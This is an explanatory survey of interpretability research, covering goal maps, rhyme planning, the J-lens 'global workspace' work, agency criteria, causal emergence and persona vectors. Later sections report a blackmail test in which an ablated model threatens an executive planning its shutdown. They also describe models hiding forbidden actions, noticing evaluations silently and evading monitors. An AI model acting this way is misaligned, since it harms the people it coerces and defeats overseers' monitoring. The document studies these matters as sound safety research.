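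The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it encoded. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid, but many mistakes would match even an unrelated map, because an open grid often has two equally good moves out of four. Across all moves, the decoded map also fitted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did, at 82.5% compared with about 87%.

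Interventions left open whether the map causes the model's moves, as Arghal and colleagues accept. Swapping activations at a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had read the map. The moves changed only when the researchers swapped activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. Swapping every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid.

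Models that control robots are easier to redirect. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 simulated runs. Neither fixed vectors nor one-time swaps at layers 12 to 20 redirected the robot in any of 158 runs.

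This seems to be because OpenVLA produces each movement as several tokens. An edit at the last token of the prompt can change the first of them, but the later ones can still draw on the unedited instruction. At layer 24, the researchers redirected 15 of 18 runs by overwriting the activations at every movement token, but activations that late in the network may encode particular movements rather than the goal. The edits at layer 8 have the problem of being too early, since changing the activations at the instruction's tokens there is almost like changing the instruction itself.

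When an instruction told OpenVLA not to do a task, it still did the task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed a task it was supposed to do (78%). A probe for the goal gave similar readings for "do this" and "do not do this". Another probe detected the word "not" perfectly at layer 4 and less well in later layers. The model therefore encoded the prohibition but apparently didn't use it to choose a task. Its training may be part of the reason, since none of the ten instructions used to fine-tune it contained a negation.

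### Planning a rhyme

A language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet can choose the final word before it starts the line, or it can write the line and choose a rhyming word only when it reaches the end.

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model chooses the last word of a line in advance. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features made it end the line with "habit", which is evidence that it was using a plan of its own. Adding a feature for "green" made it write a line that ended in "green", which shows that it can also follow a plan supplied by the researchers.

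*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. Forward planning happens at the end of the first line, when the model represents the coming rhyme. In backward planning, the model chooses the intervening words so that they lead up to that rhyme. The paper reports steering evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Later tests suggest that planning in many open models is more limited than in Claude.

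Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in each family the signal was clearest in the largest model. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time when they did this at its best layer. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model.

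In those models, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. If that word is "fright", the models can use it directly when producing the rhyme. The line break holds information about the rhyme, but the models don't seem to use that information.

In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, which together accounted for about 90% of the swap's effect. This is better evidence of use than steering alone, but they tested only five pairs of prompts and counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. The result therefore shows that the model carries the rhyme sound forward, but not that it has already chosen a word.

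There is less evidence of backward planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the researchers gave the models the partial line written under steering but stopped steering before the final word, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. If the steered models had chosen their words to prepare for the new rhyme, the partial line should have favoured it.

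*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude results in small open models. Edits at the line break never changed the rhyme, however strong they were, but edits using the same directions did change it where the model produced the rhyme word. The simplest explanation is that these models choose the rhyme when they reach it. However, they are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiments can't rule out that planning appears only in larger models.

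When a model writes a list, some of its activity also anticipates what comes next. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports that activity for a category such as "Africa" rises before a model switches to listing items from that category, and that steering with vectors derived from this activity can cause a switch. Like the "green" edit in Claude, this shows that the activity can direct what the model writes next, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on the activity when it switches without steering.

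## Reportable thoughts as a separate level of processing in language models

When a language model plans a rhyme or takes the unstated step from Dallas to Texas, its activations track a word that it hasn't written but could name if asked. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that representations like these form a small, distinct set in Anthropic's Claude models. The models can report them, call them up on request and reason with them, while much more processing happens automatically.

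### Global workspace theory

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation, such as those that analyse faces or maintain posture. People aren't aware of most of this work. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to many other systems, so the person can describe it, reason with it and act on it. The workspace can hold very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. The winner takes over abruptly, in a process neuroscientists call ignition.

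Conscious access in this sense concerns only what information can be used for. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it also brings subjective experience.

### The Jacobian lens

If a model can report a representation, strengthening it slightly should make the model more likely to say the corresponding word, either now or later. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this effect to find a direction for every token in the vocabulary:

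1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

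3. Multiply the result by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token at layer $\ell$.
4. To read an activation $h_\ell$, calculate $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the words that the activation most disposes the model to say.

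Averaging across texts separates a concept from how it is used in any one text. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten texts, and raises the score of "Paris" by 3 but only in the one text that requires a capital city. The average increases are 1 for "France" and 0.3 for "Paris", so the lens associates the direction mainly with France.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough J-lens directions can add up to any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive strengths. The J-space part of a typical activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. The contents that resemble a workspace appear in the layers between.

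To swap two concepts, the researchers measure an activation's strength along each concept's J-lens direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby" become 1 and 5. Distributed alignment search trains its directions to make particular swaps succeed. The J-lens directions instead come from ordinary text and stay the same in every experiment, so they can't contain a lookup table of the expected answers.

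### Reports and silent reasoning

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is less surprising because they had chosen the directions for their effect on what the model says.

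The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", which the model had to write next, and nothing about arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

The model's control over these contents was imperfect. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling it to think about the concept, but more often than not mentioning the concept at all. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to people who can't help thinking of a white bear when told not to. In some versions of the test, mentioning a concept increased how often it appeared almost as much as telling the model to focus on it, so part of the apparent control may just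 be a response to the word.

Swaps can test whether the model uses an intermediate step like "nine". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

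Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, "8", which is good evidence that the model first represents the spider and then finds the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Another example concerns backward planning, for which earlier studies had found little evidence. Claude completed a couplet with "coming fight". Swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" produced "morning light", so the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is some evidence of backward planning, though it comes from only one couplet.

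#### Testing the rest of the activation

Other directions that track the same concept might work equally well in these swaps, so the swaps don't show that the J-space is special. To test this, the researchers made vectors for concepts without using the lens. For example, they saved the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and used the two parts in separate swaps.

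| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the new vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the new vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, a trial succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, it succeeded if the expected answer ranked first. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the vectors for the first test and typically 10–15% for the second. For the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values so that later layers couldn't write the new concept there, and most of the remaining effect disappeared.

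The first column partly reflects how the researchers chose the directions, since the J-lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says. The second column is more convincing because the swapped concept is not itself the answer.

### One representation with many uses

A workspace should make the same information available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with questions about France, replacing "France" with "China" in the same way each time. The model then gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

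Swaps were less successful in a broader test. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

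Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit could have changed at most one answer if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country. That doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, which could have changed several copies at once if they shared a direction. The result is good evidence that the different types of question use a common format for the country, but weaker evidence that they rely on a single shared copy.

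The model's weights are also consistent with broadcasting. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space contents between positions. In one experiment, the researchers added a concept's direction while the model read a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after they ablated the top 1% of these heads. In ordinary text, this ablation changed the most likely next token at just 5% of positions, while ablating random heads changed it at 2%.

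### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so the J-space encoded the language even when the model was continuing the passage. However, the model didn't depend on that encoding to continue the passage. It kept writing in Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language from somewhere else.

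Sometimes the relevant information doesn't appear in the J-space. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

They also ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was already likely to say next. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, recognising grammatical sentences and extracting answers from a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation, and its summaries, translations, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

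The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space.

It is hard to predict which abilities will survive. The ability to answer multiple-choice questions about facts did, for instance, but not the ability to answer trivia questions without answer choices. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space. But that would make the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition, so testing it requires another way to decide which tasks are automatic.

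The J-space also isn't strictly a self-contained level of abstraction, because its current contents aren't enough to predict its later ones. New contents come from processing outside it, and the researchers haven't determined what causes a representation to enter.

### Whether word prediction is enough to explain it

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to respond to the work, explains why we might expect a space like this even without relying on a theory of consciousness. A transformer that computes something in several steps has to keep the intermediate results in its residual stream. If many parts of the network produce or use the concept of basketball, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Because the concept often leads the model to say "basketball" later, training on text could align that direction with the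 word.

This argument makes the main finding more plausible, and the reviewer considers the evidence for a kind of working memory strong. But it weakens the inference that the model resembles a brain, since ordinary pressure to predict text could produce the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues similarly explain that the J-space consists of words because a language model can act only by producing tokens. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

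The reviewer considers another explanation for some of the swaps, that a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital to get "Paris", without first identifying France. The difference in timing is evidence against this for Claude. But when the reviewer reproduced the swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer were about equally effective on some prompts, so the two-step interpretation may not hold for every model and question.

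### What the lens can't find

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so we should expect the workspace it finds to consist of words. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two tokens. A concept with no short name may not appear clearly. The lens also gives an unordered list, so seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't tell us how the model connects them.

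Gurnee and colleagues accept these limits and acknowledge that the early layers may appear empty only because the lens fails there. One of their experiments supports the boundary without relying on the lens. They replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other, much like ignition in the brain.

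Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the lens's average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each Jacobian, mostly discarding the noisy ones. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

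Independent programmers have also rebuilt the method for open models. *JLence* implements it for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and checks the Jacobian against direct numerical estimates. Such checks confirm the calculation, but they don't test whether the method has found a workspace.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Tait denies that there is any workspace. Within one pass through a standard transformer, information moves only forward, so no central space can send it back to the systems it came from. Tait considers "J-space" just a name for the spaces between layers, translated into words.

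Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture differs from the brain's and lacks its feedback. They also found no clearly separate specialist systems that compete for entry. They argue that a network with enough layers can imitate a limited number of rounds of feedback, with later layers doing what a second round would do. A model can also write a result down and read it again, although words limit how much of its thinking it can carry forward this way.

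That seems a fair answer if the question is whether many processes can use the same information, but it is less satisfactory if feedback is essential to the theory. The limit on capacity is also only roughly similar. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them appeared in the lens at a time. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

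Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the evidence that an analogue of the workspace emerges in language models. In their view, being conscious of information just means that the information has entered the workspace, which could in principle also happen in a machine. They require both global availability, which the France and China swaps test, and self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about oneself and reason with it.

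The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. When the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the lens usually showed the concept anyway. It also showed "damn" in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the base model, which had learned only to predict text, the figures were 30% and 17%. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. But the words may be a response to the instruction itself, since the researchers didn't show that failing to suppress the concept caused them.

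Ablating the J-space also made the model use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and an imagined person's, so the change isn't specific evidence about how the model represents itself. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work does not demonstrate whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the old aim as breaking models into understandable components and working out how these produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing "model cognition at different levels of abstraction".

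One reason is that researchers have found it difficult to explain the mechanisms fully but are having more success translating activations into text. Another is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a description in terms of concepts can address that more directly than a list of neurons.

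A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the new approach to a blackmail test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the directions for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. According to the review, however, the ablation may simply stop the model from writing that it is being tested, and what it writes affects what it does next.

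Other tools produce descriptions instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped reveal cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true explanations. The J-lens takes much less compute and stays closer to the model's computation, though it gives only a list of tokens.

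Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text for some of its monitoring, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The J-lens in particular could miss a harmful behaviour that has become automatic through repetition, because the model may carry it out without using the J-space, just as it continues a Spanish passage after the J-space has switched to French.

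## When an internal level counts as an agent

The Sokoban network keeps a route in its activations for many moves, and changing that route changes the moves the network makes. This could mean that the plan is an agent inside the network, or only that the network has a plan. An agentic layer is an internal level that we can usefully describe as pursuing its own goals and that controls the levels below it. Whether trained networks contain agentic layers depends partly on what we count as an agent, and researchers have proposed very different tests.

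### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit observes that agents often consist of other agents, as a corporation consists of departments. Kulveit counts something as an agent if it helps to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance towards it, which means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. This usually works for an ant colony but not for a crowd in a shopping centre. Hierarchical agency requires at least two levels that both count as agents.

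Kulveit suggests that training could produce an AI made of "smaller AIs", one concerned with being helpful, another with being harmless, and so on. This is a way of thinking about AI systems rather than a finding about any particular one. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that treats wholes and parts as the same kind of object and can describe conflicts between them, but knows of none.

A review published below the post offers a simple model in which a choice is intentional if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the only best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Either player's flip could be intentional, because that player might want the two results to match but believe that the other will somehow counter any fixed choice. Flipping would then produce a match half the time, while choosing heads or tails never would.

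The pair, however, can't have intended to flip two coins. Two flips produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their value to the pair is the average value of the four results. At least one result must be as good as that average, and the pair could get it for certain by choosing it directly. A group of agents is therefore not automatically an agent.

Kulveit's test is easy to apply, but the answer depends on who is predicting the network's behavior. Someone who knows only the rules of Sokoban gains a lot from assuming that the network wants to solve the puzzle, while someone who can trace the network's weights gains less.

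### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water well, but it isn't an agent under this test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

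Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these numbers. So does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If the mouse learns about either change and starts choosing left, it passes the test. It needs a chance to learn, for instance over many trials, because even an agent will go the wrong way if someone moves the cheese once without warning.

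A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because its weights no longer change.

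In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Baccetti and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish systems that only react, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their earlier activity. Only the last kind can be an agent, though having such rules isn't enough by itself.

A network with fixed weights might pass either test. A language model that reads that two buttons in a game have swapped functions may start pressing the other one. Its weights stay the same, but its activations change, and so does the way it responds to the rest of the game. Fixed weights alone therefore don't show that a network's policy is fixed.

 

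### Causes that exist only at a higher level

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) uses integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, to examine a system's internal structure instead of its behaviour. The theory's central quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's parts constrain one another. To calculate it, researchers cut the system where the cut makes the least difference and measure how much changes. The set of parts with the highest Φ has a causal border that separates it from its surroundings.

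One example is a simulated agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others. Its network has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. Each hidden unit and motor consists of 10 to 17 logic gates, which update four times for every update of the unit. Integrated information (Φ) was 0.213 for the three hidden units and 0.032 for the 43 gates inside them.

Albantakis and colleagues also looked for the cause of a move to the left, which requires one motor to be on and the other off. At the level of the gates, each motor's output had a cause, but the combination had none of its own because the two outputs shared no direct inputs. At the level of the larger units, the combination had its own cause, a particular state of one sensor and two hidden units. They conclude that the gates are enough to predict the move but not to explain it.

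They designed the gates to form these units, so the example shows that a macro agent is possible, but not that training produces one. The test is also hard to use, because their software couldn't fully calculate Φ even for 43 gates and they had to rely on shortcuts.

Another difficulty is that Φ is zero whenever information flows only forwards, as it does within one pass through a standard transformer. A network with loops that runs for a fixed number of steps can be converted into a longer network without loops that gives the same outputs. Using Φ as a test of agency could therefore have the strange result that the original counts as an agent and the copy doesn't, although they behave identically. This objection may not apply to Φ as a test of consciousness.

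### Causal emergence

The idea that a higher level can have causes of its own is also part of Hoel's more general theory of causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about its causes and effects than a complete one.

The theory measures it with effective information. A researcher sets the system to each of its states equally often and records what happens next. Effective information is how much the starting state $C$ reveals about the next state $E$:

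$$EI = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with probability one third each. From D, it stays at D. If a researcher starts it in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so $H(E)$ is 2 bits. The next state is certain if the system started at D, but starting at A, B or C leaves three equally likely next states, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Effective information is therefore $2 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.58 \approx 0.81$ bits.

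If we group A, B and C into one state, that state always leads to itself, and so does D. With two equally likely starting states and no uncertainty about what follows, effective information is 1 bit. Hoel compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code, which uses fewer distinct messages so that each one arrives reliably.

#### The choice of interventions

In a blog post, Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain comes from normalisation. The two calculations use different experiments. Starting in each of the four states equally often means starting in the group three quarters of the time. Starting in the group half the time means using A, B and C one sixth of the time each, and D half the time. If both descriptions use the same experiment, they tie:

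| How often each state is used | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Equal weight on the two groups | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

The coarse description scores higher only if we compare its score in the second row with the detailed description's in the first. It can never score higher within the same row, because the exact state determines the group. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) finds the same thing in an example about software faults, where the gain disappears once both descriptions use the same weights.

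*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, adds that maximising effective information can group states with quite different effects. It compares this to treating total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease when two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects, so the result of raising the total depends on which kind is raised. The order of the calculation can also matter. In one three-state system, grouping the states and then running the system for two steps gives a two-state description, but running it for two steps first leads to no grouping.

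Hoel replies to the objection about interventions that the distribution favouring the coarse description may sometimes occur naturally. That could be true of a particular system, but someone would have to check. In a neural network, the natural distribution comes from the network's inputs. Like steering, a score based on artificial interventions shows what a variable could do, but not how much the network's ordinary behaviour depends on it.

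#### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with a score equal to determinism plus specificity minus 1, which ranges from 0 to 1. Determinism is high when each cause reliably leads to one effect, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. Hoel still recommends giving every state equal weight at each scale, but argues that gains no longer depend on this.

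The four-state example supports that claim. Using the weights from the first row of the table for both descriptions, the score is 0.41 for the four states and 0.81 for the two groups. But some algebra shows where the gain comes from. For a description with $n$ states,

$$\text{score} = \frac{H(E) - H(E \mid C)}{\log_2 n}$$

Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The score divides this by the most each description could carry, which is 2 bits for the four states and 1 bit for the two groups. The coarse description therefore scores higher under the revised theory because it uses its fewer distinctions more efficiently, not because it contains more information.

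Hoel would say that information for prediction is the wrong standard. Someone could predict a thermostat's reading from the exact position of every particle in the room. But a reading of 20°C requires that temperature, not any particular arrangement of particles, since many arrangements would produce it. This is a good reason to prefer the temperature as an explanation, though it is less clear that this gives the temperature causal power beyond that of the particles.

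*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory to every possible grouping and credits a level only if it improves on all the finer levels beneath it. In a six-state example, the detailed description scores 0.63, one grouping scores 0.13, and another with the same number of groups scores 0.84. The method can therefore tell a sensible level from an arbitrary one. However, it requires the probability of every transition, and even eight states have 4,140 possible groupings, so it is far from practical for a language model.

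The score doesn't involve goals either. The four-state system gets a perfect 1 when its two groups have equal weight, but it is plainly not an agent. Causal emergence could help identify a level worth describing, but we would need a separate reason to call that level an agent.

### An argument for agentic layers

The case that training produces agents inside networks can be put in three premises:

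1. Training forms representations of goals or plans.
2. These representations control lower-level processing.
3. A level that does this, and adapts to the consequences of its actions, is an agent.

If some level in a trained network also adapts in this way, the network contains an agentic layer.

The evidence for the first premise is good in some networks, but the network behind the subgoal controllers learned to predict recorded agents, so the subgoals it encoded originally belonged to those agents. This matters less for the Sokoban network, which learned from its own rewards. But behaviour alone can't establish the premise, because the Sokoban network also prefers short routes without representing their length.

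The usual worry about the second premise is that researchers can steer a network with a representation it doesn't normally use. Editing and erasing the Sokoban plans largely answers this. Another worry, which philosophers call causal exclusion, is about the word "control". A plan is a coarser description of what some of the neurons are doing, not a separate object that acts on them. If the neurons already account for the move, the plan may seem to play no part in causing it.

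Aaronson answers that both descriptions can be true. A person can scratch their nose because it itched, even though the nose consists of particles that obey physical laws. That seems right, and it is enough for the second premise. It also makes the premise less exciting, because the plan controls the moves only in the sense that earlier activations affect later ones in a way we can summarise as a plan.

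The third premise is the weakest. When a route runs into a wall, the Sokoban network abandons it and extends another. The network's weights revise the plan, so the adaptation seems to belong to the network as a whole, and the revision doesn't make the plan itself an agent.

Finding a way round a wall also isn't the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require. The thermostat responds to the temperature but still fails when the heater's effect changes. A better test would swap the effects of "left" and "right" in Sokoban, give the network enough steps to detect the swap, and check whether its moves change without retraining. Even if they did, researchers would still have to show that the planning level caused the change.

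### Fixed layers underneath

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a different reason for doubt. Bennett describes every system as a stack of layers, each consisting of behaviour of the layer below. A model runs on a software library, which runs on more basic software, which runs on a graphics processor. Engineers designed the lower layers, which stay fixed while the model runs, so adaptation happens only near the top.

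In an animal, cells pursue their own goals, and organs and organisms arise from what the cells do together. Each level can adapt, whereas a processor removed from a computer does nothing on its own.

Bennett supports this with a theorem, the Law of the Stack. It measures a policy's "weakness", the number of more specific behaviours it still allows. A weak policy is a flexible one. If the policy at one layer has weakness $|E|$, then at the next layer up

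$$\epsilon + |O| \leq 2^{|E|}$$

where $|O|$ is the number of correct outputs, and $\epsilon$ is how many further behaviours the most flexible correct policy allows. If the lower policy allows only 3 behaviours, the left side can't exceed 8. For it to reach 1,000, the lower policy must allow at least 10.

The limit grows so fast that it may rarely matter. A processor with a fixed instruction set can still run an enormous variety of programs. The theorem shows that an adaptable layer needs a flexible layer beneath it, but a layer can be flexible without learning. Bennett also restricts the claim to the dominant kinds of current AI, accepts that adaptable hardware is possible, and uses "intelligent" to mean efficient at adapting.

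Bennett's layers also differ from the levels inside a network. People designed the processor, but training produced the Sokoban plans. Fixed hardware doesn't prevent a learned level from adapting, just as fixed laws of chemistry don't prevent a cell from adapting. Bennett's comparison is a stronger argument against the idea that networks are made of agents at every level. A cell can stop cooperating with the body, as in cancer, but a neuron in a trained network has no obvious goals of its own that could conflict with the network's.

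### Character traits

A trait such as flattery isn't a plan, but it can affect a model's answers on almost any subject. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to monitor and control such traits. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook. An automated process collects activations from contrasting responses, some that show the trait and some that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

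$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. *Persona vectors* found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The paper used them to track changes in a model's character during use, and to predict and control shifts caused by training.

OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature for a "toxic persona", and steering with this feature made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker.

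In 2026, Anthropic reported finding a direction in the activations of several open models, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how closely a model resembles its usual helpful persona. The researchers found it by mapping the activations for many characters, and it is also associated with helpful, professional human characters. The textbook also describes work that made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, and combined them by adding and subtracting.

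These results are good evidence that one high-level variable can shift many behaviours. The evidence is stronger than steering alone would provide because the vectors also track natural changes. But a persona vector is more like a setting than an agent, since it doesn't choose actions and has no way to detect their effects.

### Comparing the candidates

The criteria give different answers for the internal levels that researchers have found:

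| Candidate | Does it help to assume it has goals? | Would it adapt to different consequences? |
|---|---|---|
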